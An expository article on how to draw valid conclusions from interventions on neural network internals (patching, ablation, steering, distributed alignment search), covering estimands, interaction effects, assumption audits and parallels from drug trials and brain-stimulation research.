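# From Intervention Effects to Mechanisms in Neural Networks: Target Engagement, Specificity, Dose Response and Replication

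## Interventions on model internals and the claims built on them

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Its main experimental method is the intervention. A researcher changes some of the network's internal numbers while it processes an input, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. Few sciences allow experiments this precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and set every small variable exactly.

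*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes that several standard methods share this template, and that researchers treat the results as evidence about the network's natural mechanism, meaning the computation it carries out on ordinary inputs with no intervention. This inference assumes that the edited network is in a state it could plausibly have reached by itself. If that assumption fails, the explanation can be wrong even when the measured effect is real.

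### Layers, activations and the residual stream

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, the network design that most of this research studies. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position's vector separately. An activation is the set of numbers computed at a given point inside the network for a given input.

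Neither module overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe one layer by an equation that amounts to this:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier modules have added. An edit to the stream can reach every later module, including ones the researcher did not have in mind. Several modules can also add the same information, so a network may hold it in duplicate.

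After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. Researchers comparing two candidate answers often record the logit difference, which is one answer's logit minus the other's. This measure detects very small shifts, but it can also change substantially without changing what the network writes. For example, the difference may shrink from 2 to 0.5 while the same word remains the most probable. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore treats next-token probabilities and written text as separate outcomes that can't substitute for each other.

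### Patching, ablation, steering and DAS on one example

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, worked with verb agreement because no model can solve the task without information about the subject's number. To choose correctly between "is" and "are" after "The key in the hall", a transformer has to carry that information from "key" to the end of the phrase.

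The network below is invented and small enough to check by hand. The site of the intervention (its layer, token position and component) is the residual stream at "hall" in some middle layer, where the activation has only two units. A plural subject contributes (1, 1) to this activation and a singular one (−1, −1). A person contributes (1, −1) and a thing (−1, 1). Later layers add the two units, and the sum is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

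| Subject | Activation | Score | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| the key | (−2, 0) | −2 | is |
| the keys | (0, 2) | 2 | are |
| the pilot | (0, −2) | −2 | is |
| the pilots | (2, 0) | 2 | are |

In each formula, h is the activation in the run that the researcher edits and h′ is the activation after the edit. Every edit starts from "the key".

*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another. If s is the activation at the same site in the other run, then

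h′ = s

Patching from "the keys" gives (0, 2), which raises the score from −2 to 2 and changes the verb to "are". Patching from "the pilots" gives (2, 0) and also produces "are", but changes the noun's kind from thing to person as well. Copying only the first unit from "the keys" gives (0, 0) and a score of zero, meaning no preference, because each unit mixes number and kind. A published patching score usually averages over many pairs of inputs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes explicit that such a score describes the particular population of intervention tests that were averaged.

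*Ablation* removes a contribution. The bluntest version sets the whole activation to zero, to an average, or to a value resampled from another input. A finer version removes one direction. If u is a vector of length 1 along that direction, then

h′ = h − (h·u)u

where h·u measures how far the activation extends along u. The direction for number is (1, 1) divided by √2. Removing it from (−2, 0) leaves (−1, 1), which still marks a thing but scores zero, so the network has no ground for choosing either verb. Real networks may hold a property along several directions. Lasri and colleagues therefore train a linear classifier to predict number, project out the direction it found, train another on what remains, and continue until they can no longer extract the property.

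*Steering* adds a vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. A common choice for v is the average activation over one kind of example minus the average over the other kind. The plural average in the table is (1, 1) and the singular average is (−1, −1), so v = (2, 2). At α = 1 the edit turns (−2, 0) into (0, 2), which is exactly the activation for "the keys". At α = 5 it gives (8, 10) and a score of 18. The verb is again "are", but none of the four sentences produces an activation like this one. Activations unlike those that ordinary inputs produce are called off-distribution.

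*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) starts from the problem that patching single units ran into. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it to handle variables that lie across many units at once. The method changes coordinates, patches in the new coordinates, and changes back. In a form close to the one that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use, the edit is

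h′ = R⁻¹((I − D)Rh + DRs)

R is the change of coordinates, D keeps the coordinates that the researcher wants to swap and sets the others to zero, and I is the identity matrix, so I − D keeps the rest. In the example, R rotates the axes by 45 degrees, which puts number on one new axis and kind on the other. "The key" becomes (−√2, √2) and "the pilots" becomes (√2, −√2). Replacing only the number coordinate of "the key" with that of "the pilots" gives (√2, √2). Rotating back gives (0, 2), the activation for "the keys", which is plural like "the pilots" but still refers to a thing.

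In a real model, nobody knows the right axes beforehand. The researcher hypothesizes an algorithm, here "find the subject's number, then choose the matching verb", and works out which verb it would produce if its number variable came from the other sentence. Gradient descent then adjusts R, with the network's weights frozen, to make the patched network produce that verb as often as possible. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Because the search selects axes for producing the predicted output, a high score is weaker evidence about the network than the same score would be for axes chosen in advance.

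### What an experimenter may conclude

Researchers draw conclusions of quite different strength from such work. For the verb example they run as follows.

- Decoding claim: a classifier can recover the subject's number from the activation at this site.
- Effect claim: changing the activation at this site changes the verb.
- Variable claim: the change in number, and nothing else in the edit, changed the verb.
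- Mechanism claim: on ordinary sentences, the network chooses its verb by using the number at this site.

The decoding claim is weak because it needs no intervention. In the table above, a classifier could tell persons from things perfectly even though the score does not depend on that distinction. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding *functional* if the model relies on it for its predictions and *spurious* if it does not. They argue that extractability is necessary but not sufficient for use.

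An intervention supports the effect claim directly, because the two runs differ only in the edit and its consequences. Even this claim holds only for a particular estimand, the exact combination of inputs, intervention and outcome measure used in the experiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that words like "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different estimands in different papers.

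The variable claim does not follow, because an edit usually changes more than the variable it is named for. The patch from "the pilots" changed both number and kind, so the switch to "are" cannot by itself show which of them mattered. Averaging can have the same problem. If the plural sentences in a researcher's sample were also longer, the steering vector would contain length as well as number. An edit may also just damage the activation. The network still produces an output, and if it tends to default to "are", almost any large disturbance will look like a successful edit toward the plural.

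Even if the experimenter has dealt with all of that and number did produce the change, the mechanism claim can still be false. In a rewired version of the example, later layers read the number from the word "key" itself, which adds −2 to the score for a singular subject and 2 for a plural one. The site at "hall" has no effect unless the sum of its two units goes above 2 or below −2, in which case only the excess is added to the score. On all four sentences the sum is 2 or −2, so the site contributes nothing. Steering at α = 1 has no effect either. At α = 2 the activation becomes (2, 4), which sums to 6. The excess of 4 raises the score from −2 to 2, and the network writes "are". The edit set the number to plural and produced a plural verb, but it did so through a hidden pathway, a route that the network never takes on its own.

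Patching from "the keys" would have exposed the mistake, since it leaves the rewired network's verb unchanged. More generally, Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the model, but the converse does not hold. Swapping in recorded values is not complete protection, though. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce combinations outside the natural set, for most shapes that set can take. The half-patched (0, 0) above is one such combination, since no sentence in the table produces it.

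Another gap opens when researchers assemble a mechanism from separate measurements. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider two connected sites with outputs a and b, where b normally equals ma + c. Patching the upstream site lets b recompute, so b − ma − c stays at zero. Patching the downstream site leaves a at its original value a₀, so a − a₀ stays at zero. It follows that the product

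(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero in every experiment that patches one site at a time. Anyone can add a multiple of it to a proposed mechanism and obtain a different mechanism that fits the same data equally well. Changing both sites together can tell the two apart. The ambiguity grows with the size of the circuit: if the candidate mechanisms are cubic polynomials and the connections have this simple linear form, single-site patching leaves 30 percent of the dimensions of that class undetected with two sites and 71.4 percent with five.

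Interventions that have no effect can mislead in the opposite direction. If a network stores the subject's number in two places and either one suffices, ablating one won't change the verb form, even though the network normally uses that copy. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from unchanged performance that a network does not use the information.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, sensibly argue that a controlled effect supports a causal claim about the manipulation, but that an account of the unmodified computation needs further evidence. Many papers overlook this distinction. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, describes a habit of treating a match between an explanation and the model's behavior as if it established that the proposed mechanism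 causes that behavior.

### Four tests

Four tests with precedents in medicine and neuroscience can provide the further evidence. Each addresses a different rival explanation, so passing one does not make up for failing another.

*Target engagement* is evidence that an intervention changed the intended variable and that later computation used the changed value. For example, an intervention meant to make a sentence's subject plural may change the verb. Without evidence of target engagement, the verb may have changed for some other reason while later layers still treated the subject as singular.

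*Specificity* is the part of an effect that disappears when the intervention is replaced with a comparable one that doesn't target the variable. Measuring it tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. In the original example, adding (2, −2), a vector as long as (2, 2), leaves the verb at "is".

*Dose response* is how an effect changes with the strength of the intervention. Measuring it helps rule out effects that appear only at strengths greater than any the network produces on its own. The original network's score rises by 4 per unit of α from the start, whereas the rewired network's score stays at −2 until α passes 1.

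*Replication* means obtaining the result again with new data, sites, training runs, models or research teams. It tests whether the original result was an accident of the sentences chosen, the random starting point of one training run, or the decisions of one group of analysts.

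## What random assignment of an intervention establishes

All four tests compare measured effects, and a measured effect is nearly always an average. The experimenter draws an input X from some distribution D of prompts and an intervention I from some distribution Π of edits, which covers the choice of site, donor, direction and strength. The edited run yields a score Y, for instance 1 if the verb changes and 0 if it doesn't. The estimand is the expected score:

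θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π

The value of θ depends on both distributions. Suppose the original network from the verb example receives only "the key" as input, and the edit copies in the whole activation of a donor sentence. If the experimenter draws donors from the two plural sentences, the verb changes every time and θ is 1. If the donors come from all four sentences, θ is 0.5, even though the network is the same.

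Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, apply this view to the search for circuits, the subnetworks that researchers think produce a behavior. They define a component's importance as its average effect over pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. They computed exact effects for single inputs in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 parallel attention units called heads, and found that the effects varied widely between inputs from the same task. An average over a small set of prompts can therefore differ substantially from the population average.

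### What is left for randomization to do

No patient in a clinical trial both takes the drug and goes without it, so researchers have to compare different people. The comparison is fair only if the groups are *exchangeable*, meaning alike, apart from the treatment, in everything that could influence the outcome. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* points out that investigators cannot measure or even identify most of the ways two groups may differ. If doctors chose who got the drug, sicker patients might get it more often. Random assignment prevents a patient's condition from influencing which treatment they get, whether or not anyone recorded that condition.

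Random assignment does not guarantee matching groups. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* retells the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's example of the smallest possible trial, in which a coin flip assigns two patients to different arms. If one patient is healthier at the start, the arms are unequal whichever way the coin falls, and that alone may explain a difference at the end. On Greenland's account, as summarized in *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences*, randomization gives an estimate that is right on average over many hypothetical repetitions. It also lets researchers make severe imbalance as unlikely as they like by enlarging the groups.

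Experiments on neural networks don't need random assignment because the researcher can run the same input with and without the edit, changing nothing else. For a fixed input and edit, the computation is deterministic, so the effect on that input is an exact number. A model may pick words at random when it writes text, but the probabilities for the next word are still exact. Randomly choosing which prompts to edit would only discard half of each comparison.

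Random sampling is still useful for choosing which prompts, donors and directions to test, because it lets a researcher generalize from the sample to the population it came from, with a valid margin of error. Random donors can also separate the effects of some attributes from those of others. In the verb example, half of the plural donors and half of the singular donors are persons, and the rest are things, so a difference between the average effects of plural and singular donors can't come from whether the donor is a person or a thing. It could still come from anything that always accompanies the plural, such as the final "s" on the noun.

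Randomization balances the inputs that receive an edit, but it doesn't change what the edit contains. If a steering vector mixes number with sentence length, more sampling won't separate their effects. Social scientists who study conversations with AI have a similar problem, because assigning respondents to an "uncivil" condition doesn't determine which messages they exchange. As *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains, the difference in outcomes measures the effect of the assignment, and attributing it to uncivil messages requires further assumptions.

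Statisticians distinguish *estimation*, which concerns how precisely finite data determine a quantity, from *identification*, which concerns whether even unlimited data of the same kind could answer the question. Of the two verb networks, for example, only the original normally uses the number at "hall", but steering at α = 2 makes both the original and the rewired network write "are" after all four sentences. A researcher could repeat that test a million times on random prompts, report a 100 percent success rate with a negligible margin of error, and still not know which network they had tested.

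### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Amir Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (CIF) presents a method for estimating θ. The researcher declares D, Π and a score between 0 and 1, and CIF computes an interval for θ that stays valid however often the researcher checks the results along the way.

The checking matters because researchers rarely fix the number of runs in advance and stick to it. They look after 100 runs, look again after 500, and stop when the result seems clear. For a number of runs n fixed beforehand and an error rate δ, a standard bound due to Hoeffding gives the margin

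√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000 this is 0.043. But every extra look is another chance to stop on a fluke. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest version in CIF divides the error allowance over all possible stopping points, giving the nth one

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ. Replacing δ with δₙ in the formula makes it possible to stop at any time, but raises the margin at n = 1,000 from 0.043 to 0.095.

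CIF also has a sharper version that works like a betting game. For each candidate value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the scores will not average m. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. The researcher can therefore drop m from the interval if the gambler reaches 20 dollars. Wrong values drop out quickly when the scores vary little.

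Researchers who search for failures, or who scan many components and report the best one, need further corrections. With CIF, they can test suspicious interventions more often and then give those results less weight, so that the average still refers to the original Π. For scans, Asiaee lists dividing δ by the number of components as one option. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this gives an error rate of about 0.00035 per head.

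One experiment used a small network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits with over 98 percent accuracy. Asiaee built simplified versions of it that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. For each pair of images, the test went through the retained units and, with probability p, replaced each unit's value on one image with its value on the other. It made the matching replacements in the simplified network and recorded whether both networks predicted the same digit. With 256 units kept, the rates of agreement were as follows:

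| How the simplified network was built | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merge units with fitted linear maps | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keep units chosen at random | 0.521 | 0.954 |

At p = 0.5 no simplified network came near 0.90, the lowest threshold Asiaee set. At p = 0.1 all three in the table passed it, and the one that kept the most variable units needed 64 runs under the betting method, compared with 1,141 under the simpler bound. So the same explanation is 69 or 99 percent faithful depending on Π. The bottom row shows that even a random half of the units passes at p = 0.1, so passing that test is little evidence that the chosen units are the ones that matter.

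The other main experiment used the standard indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Asiaee copied the activations of selected heads from a clean run into a corrupted one and measured how much of the lost preference for the right name came back, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sets of 3 to 13 heads all recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 on average. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about 0.070 with the simpler bound and 0.005 with the betting method. The 13-head set passed 0.95 after 357 runs and the 3-head set after 840.

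These answers are precise, but a 3-head account and a 13-head account of the same behavior both pass, so the certificate doesn't establish which one is the circuit. Asiaee states that CIF addresses estimation and leaves identification open, including whether the chosen score captures the mechanism of interest.

### Interaction effects in patching

Even the size of a single component's effect depends on how the researcher sets up the comparison. There are two common ways to patch. *Noising* starts from the clean run and replaces one component's value with its corrupted value, which measures what the network loses. *Denoising* starts from the corrupted run and restores one component's clean value, which measures what the network regains. The loss and the gain can differ, although many people would expect them to match.

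Suppose the output is y = a × b, with clean values (1, 1) and corrupted values (0, 0).

| Run | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with a removed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with a restored | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a destroys the whole output, so its effect under noising is 1. Restoring a alone recovers none of the output, so its effect under denoising is 0. The same holds for b, so the two effects add up to 2 under noising, although the output is only 1, and to 0 under denoising.

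Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove what separates the two measurements. Denoising estimates the *pure indirect effect* (PIE), the effect through the component alone. Noising estimates the *natural indirect effect* (NIE), which equals PIE plus an interaction term:

INT = y(clean) − y(component removed) − y(component restored) + y(corrupted)

In the example, INT = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. INT measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. If either component suffices, as in y = a + b − ab, the pattern reverses, so restoring a raises y by 1, removing it leaves y unchanged, and INT is −1. For a sum, y = a + b, INT is zero and both methods give the same effect.

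In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that denoising a single input of an AND gate has no visible effect, and neither does noising a single input of an OR gate. This problem also affects automated searches. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a search will recover at most half of an AND gate if it discards an input because denoising that input alone changes nothing.

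Transformers are especially prone to this interaction because the residual stream carries information past every component. When one head receives its corrupted value, the information that bypasses it stays clean, and later layers combine the two. The size of INT depends on how much the component changes, how much the rest of the stream changes, and how strongly the way later layers combine them departs from addition. If the corrupted values in the multiplication example were (0.5, 0.5), both changes would be half as large and INT would fall from 1 to 0.25. If later layers only added their inputs, INT would be zero however large the changes were.

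Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs from the indirect-object task. Each corrupted prompt used three different names, so that none repeated. The most striking case is head 9 in layer 9, which helps copy the right name to the output. Restoring it raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head does. Removing it costs only 0.294, because the interaction is −2.281, and it drops to twelfth place. Neither ranking is safe to use alone:

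- Four backup heads that behave like the main name-copying heads rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.
- Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by NIE. Only one of them does by PIE, since restoring them in a prompt with no repeated name gives them nothing to work on.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the choice of method. On the same task, the NIE and PIE rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names. With three different names, the correlation was 0.509, and it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. On subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by a single word, the correlation was 0.996.

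Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but shift the output toward the wrong name when it is ablated. Measuring their effect only in the intact network would therefore give the wrong sign for the damaged one.

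Some interactions are small. Kadu and colleagues tested whether a name-copying head's effect in this circuit carries over when an upstream head changes, using four runs that combine the clean and changed outputs of the two heads. With the name-copying head's own output held fixed, its effect shifted by only 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its size criteria in all 8 sentence templates. These results don't conflict with those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who let everything around the head change at once, because Kadu and colleagues tested only one connection. Kadu and colleagues treat their result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

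Artificial test cases may be falsely reassuring. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from programs, where the right answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such models. They recommend measuring and reporting INT instead of trying to remove it. Sampling more prompts cannot replace that step. It would narrow the margins around 0.294 and 2.575, but both numbers are correct and measure different things about the same head.

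### Matching the claim to the estimand

A researcher can estimate one quantity well and then make a claim about another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort such cases using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. They illustrate its three levels with a model that refuses harmful requests.

- Association: do certain activations go together with refusal? A yes here is a decoding claim.
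- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? A yes here is an effect claim.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to write down the estimand their claim requires and the estimand their experiment identifies, and to compare the two. A steering experiment identifies how the distribution of outputs varies as the researcher adds more of a vector. The claim that the model "has a refusal variable" requires evidence that the vector corresponds to a variable through which the model normally computes its answer. Steering alone does not show this, because the vector may mix several concepts and other vectors may work equally well. A patching experiment shows that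 a set of components is sufficient to shift the output on average. Calling the set "the mechanism" also requires showing that the behavior depends on it and that no other set would suffice.

Interventional evidence is not enough, since several explanations can fit the same interventions. The data then identify only an *equivalence class*, a set of explanations that cannot be told apart with any available test. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and cannot be told apart until somebody brings a magnet. In their view, researchers could narrow the class for a steering vector by showing that it works across different kinds of prompts, affects little else, and combines with the model's other computations as the proposed variable should.

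The third rung is easier to reach in a network than they suggest, though. A researcher can rerun the exact prompt with any activation set to any value, which a doctor can't do with a patient's illness, so a counterfactual about a specified edit has an exact answer. But "without this component" is ambiguous, because different kinds of ablation can give different results. A researcher also needs to know which activations amount to judging a request harmful before rerunning the prompt as if the model had made that judgment.

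Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rung of each method and the rung implied by the wording of each claim, and seven models then repeated the ratings from the same instructions. In 53.5 percent of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. These claims typically described an intervention in words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Excluding cases that rest only on conventional phrasing lowers the figure to 47.0 percent, and agreement between the raters was moderate. The study counts claims whose wording could mislead a reader, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

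### An audit of stated assumptions

If an experiment identifies a mechanism only under certain assumptions, readers need to know what they are. Lin and Liu's *Position* lists three that researchers usually make when they find a circuit by patching: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, patching does not switch on hidden pathways, and the outcome measure reflects the behavior of interest. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. Economists already follow a similar convention.

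Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers, using a single coder, to see how far current practice is from this. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. The other four stated none. Five papers presented a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, as if it were causal support, and three more did so with caveats. The two that kept validation and identification separate were both critiques of existing methods.

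Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers and two independent coders. Again no paper received credit for a dedicated section. They counted 19 papers that substituted a validation score for an identification argument when they settled disagreements between the coders in the paper's favor, and 26 when they settled them the other way. The coders agreed 57 percent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, which gives a kappa of 0.26 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu therefore present the counts as sensitive to the coding rule and do not estimate how common the problem is in the field.

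A more basic weakness is that the coders of the 30 papers read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not include a section on assumptions. The count of zero out of 30 was therefore nearly guaranteed, and the evidence that such sections are missing comes mainly from the ten papers in the first audit. The comparison between methods is more informative because the coders had the same kind of material for each. By the stricter count, the substitution appeared in all six papers on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into large sets of candidate features, and in all three on causal abstraction, the family that includes DAS. It appeared in only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu note that researchers had already published warnings about how activation patching can mislead.

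## Lessons from brain stimulation and inactivation

Researchers who test drugs or stimulate brains faced these problems long before anyone edited a language model's activations. They learned to gather separate evidence that a treatment was delivered, that it reached its target and that it changed the outcome. The four tests draw on their methods.

### Target engagement in drug trials

A drug's target is usually a protein that researchers believe contributes to a disease. *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* equates engagement with binding between the drug and that protein. Binding alone is not enough to treat a disease. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* lists three requirements: enough of the drug must reach the site of action for long enough, it must fully engage the target there, and it must change the target's function enough.

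If a drug fails and nobody measured these steps, it is hard to tell whether the theory of the disease was wrong or the drug never tested it. Analysts who reviewed 44 Pfizer drug programs after phase 2, when many candidates fail for lack of benefit, could not tell in 43 percent of cases whether the mechanism had been adequately tested.

Researchers can also be wrong about why a drug works. Many cancers produce a lot of a protein called MELK, and early experiments suggested that cancer cells need it to multiply. *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* reports that all 13 cancer cell lines tested could still grow after researchers disabled the MELK gene. A MELK inhibitor already in clinical trials did stop cells from dividing, but by blocking some other target. *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*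 (Lin, Giuliano and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of mistake as common among cancer drugs in trials.

The early evidence on MELK came from RNA interference, which reduces the production of a chosen protein but often reduces others too. In one such screen for genes involved in cell division, the top 34 interventions had different intended targets but produced the same result because they all lowered the same unintended protein.

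### Stimulating a brain area

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a magnetic coil held against the head to induce an electric field in the brain tissue below. Baldi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Target Engagement in a Head-to-head Clinical Trial of Dysphoric versus Anxiosomatic TMS*, distinguish *targeting* (delivering the pulse over the intended area) from *target engagement* (perturbing the region or circuit that is supposed to produce the benefit). Over the motor cortex, a muscle twitch shows immediately that the pulse has engaged its target. Other areas produce no such signal, so researchers often compare brain scans from before and after treatment.

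Baldi and colleagues measured connectivity, the degree to which activity in different brain areas rises and falls together, before and after treatment in 29 patients with depression and anxiety. The trial had randomly assigned the patients to stimulation of one of two circuits. Connectivity fell in both circuits. In the anxiety-related circuit, it fell further among the patients stimulated there, which looked like target engagement, but those patients had also started with higher connectivity. After adjustment for the starting level, the choice of target made no detectable difference. The changes in connectivity also didn't correlate with improvement in symptoms. The study could have missed a modest effect with so few patients, but a change in the intended circuit after treatment was not enough to show that targeting that circuit had caused it.

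In *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues (2021) examine the field's usual inference that if stimulating an area changes performance on a task, that area carries out the process behind the task. They point out several ways this inference can fail. The electric field can reach neighboring tissue, or the disturbance can travel along nerve fibers to a connected area that actually carries out the process. Participants may also respond to the sensations of stimulation, or to the belief that they are receiving it. The conclusion can be false even when a brain scan confirms that activity in the target changed. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the pulses may have been too weak or another area may have compensated.

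### Temporary silencing and permanent damage

A Harvard study showed how badly the effect of silencing a brain area can mislead about what that area does. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) worked with rats that earned water by pressing a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. The group had previously found that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex. But when they injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into a much smaller area of motor cortex in five trained rats, the rats' performance collapsed.

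According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky's group discovered the discrepancy by chance. Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during the injections and decided to destroy that part of it permanently. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

The conclusion that the motor cortex produces the skill was wrong, even though two further results would normally have strengthened it. Larger injections in two of the rats disrupted performance even more, so there was a dose response. A second method gave a similar result in five other rats, where activating the area with light disrupted the task but caused no visible movement at rest.

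The group then turned to zebra finches, because researchers know the circuit for birdsong much better. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. When the group temporarily silenced Nif with a drug, also in five birds, the songs lost their structure and resembled those of birds without HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had not simply leaked into HVC.

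To see what happened in the missing two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. They attempted this in 11 birds and based the main analysis on the four that lost more than 80 percent of the area. Activity in HVC dropped immediately. The birds started singing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song was back to normal by the third. Across the 11 birds, those with more damage to Nif had a greater disturbance in HVC.

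The likely explanation is that HVC can time the song without information from Nif but is adapted to a certain level of input. When the input suddenly stops, too few HVC neurons fire. The neurons later become more sensitive, which makes up for the lost input. A simulated chain of neurons reproduced this recovery, though other mechanisms could too. The explanation is an inference for the rats, because Otchy and colleagues did not record from the areas downstream of the motor cortex.

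An intervention on the pathway from Nif to HVC can ruin the song or leave it intact, depending on how the experimenter carries it out. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that using light to perturb Nif's connections in HVC for 200 milliseconds during song did not measurably change the song in the four birds tested.

### Instructive and permissive roles

Otchy and colleagues call a circuit *instructive* if it contributes essential information or computation that is not available elsewhere. A *permissive* circuit must work for the behavior to occur but supplies none of it. A radio goes silent without its antenna or its power supply, but only the antenna receives the program. On this account, Nif is permissive for adult song. It may still be instructive for other things, such as learning a song by imitation.

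Permanent damage does not always reveal which role a brain area has. If the behavior recovers, the area may have been permissive, or it may have been instructive until another area took over. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, devised a three-stage test and tried it on 13 mice that had learned to lick when they saw a faint pattern. The researchers wanted to know whether the primary visual cortex (V1) normally guides this behavior. They could silence V1 with light for a few seconds or for an entire session.

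| Stage | If V1 is permissive | If V1 is instructive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence V1 on a third of trials | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |
| Silence V1 throughout each session for six days | Recovers as other areas adjust | Recovers if another area takes over | Recovered |
| Silence V1 on a third of trials again | No longer impaired | Impaired again | Impaired again |

Only the last stage distinguishes between the two accounts. The renewed impairment suggests that the mice used V1 by default, relied on another source while V1 was unavailable, and then went back to V1.

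In the second stage, the mice did about as well in the first fifth of a daily session as at the end of the previous one. This is evidence against the possibility that a downstream area adjusted to the loss of V1 and then lost that adjustment before the last stage. Such an adjustment should also have worn off between sessions, when V1 was active again, and the mice would then have started each session badly. Prolonged light reduced V1's firing by only 76 percent, so the remaining activity may have helped the mice. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since seven other mice recovered much of their performance after surgeons removed V1 altogether.

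### Active control sites

Many TMS experiments compare stimulation with a sham session, in which participants go through the same procedure without receiving any pulses. This controls for the passage of time and expectations. An *active control site* is a second area that receives real pulses but, according to the researchers' hypothesis, plays no part in the effect.

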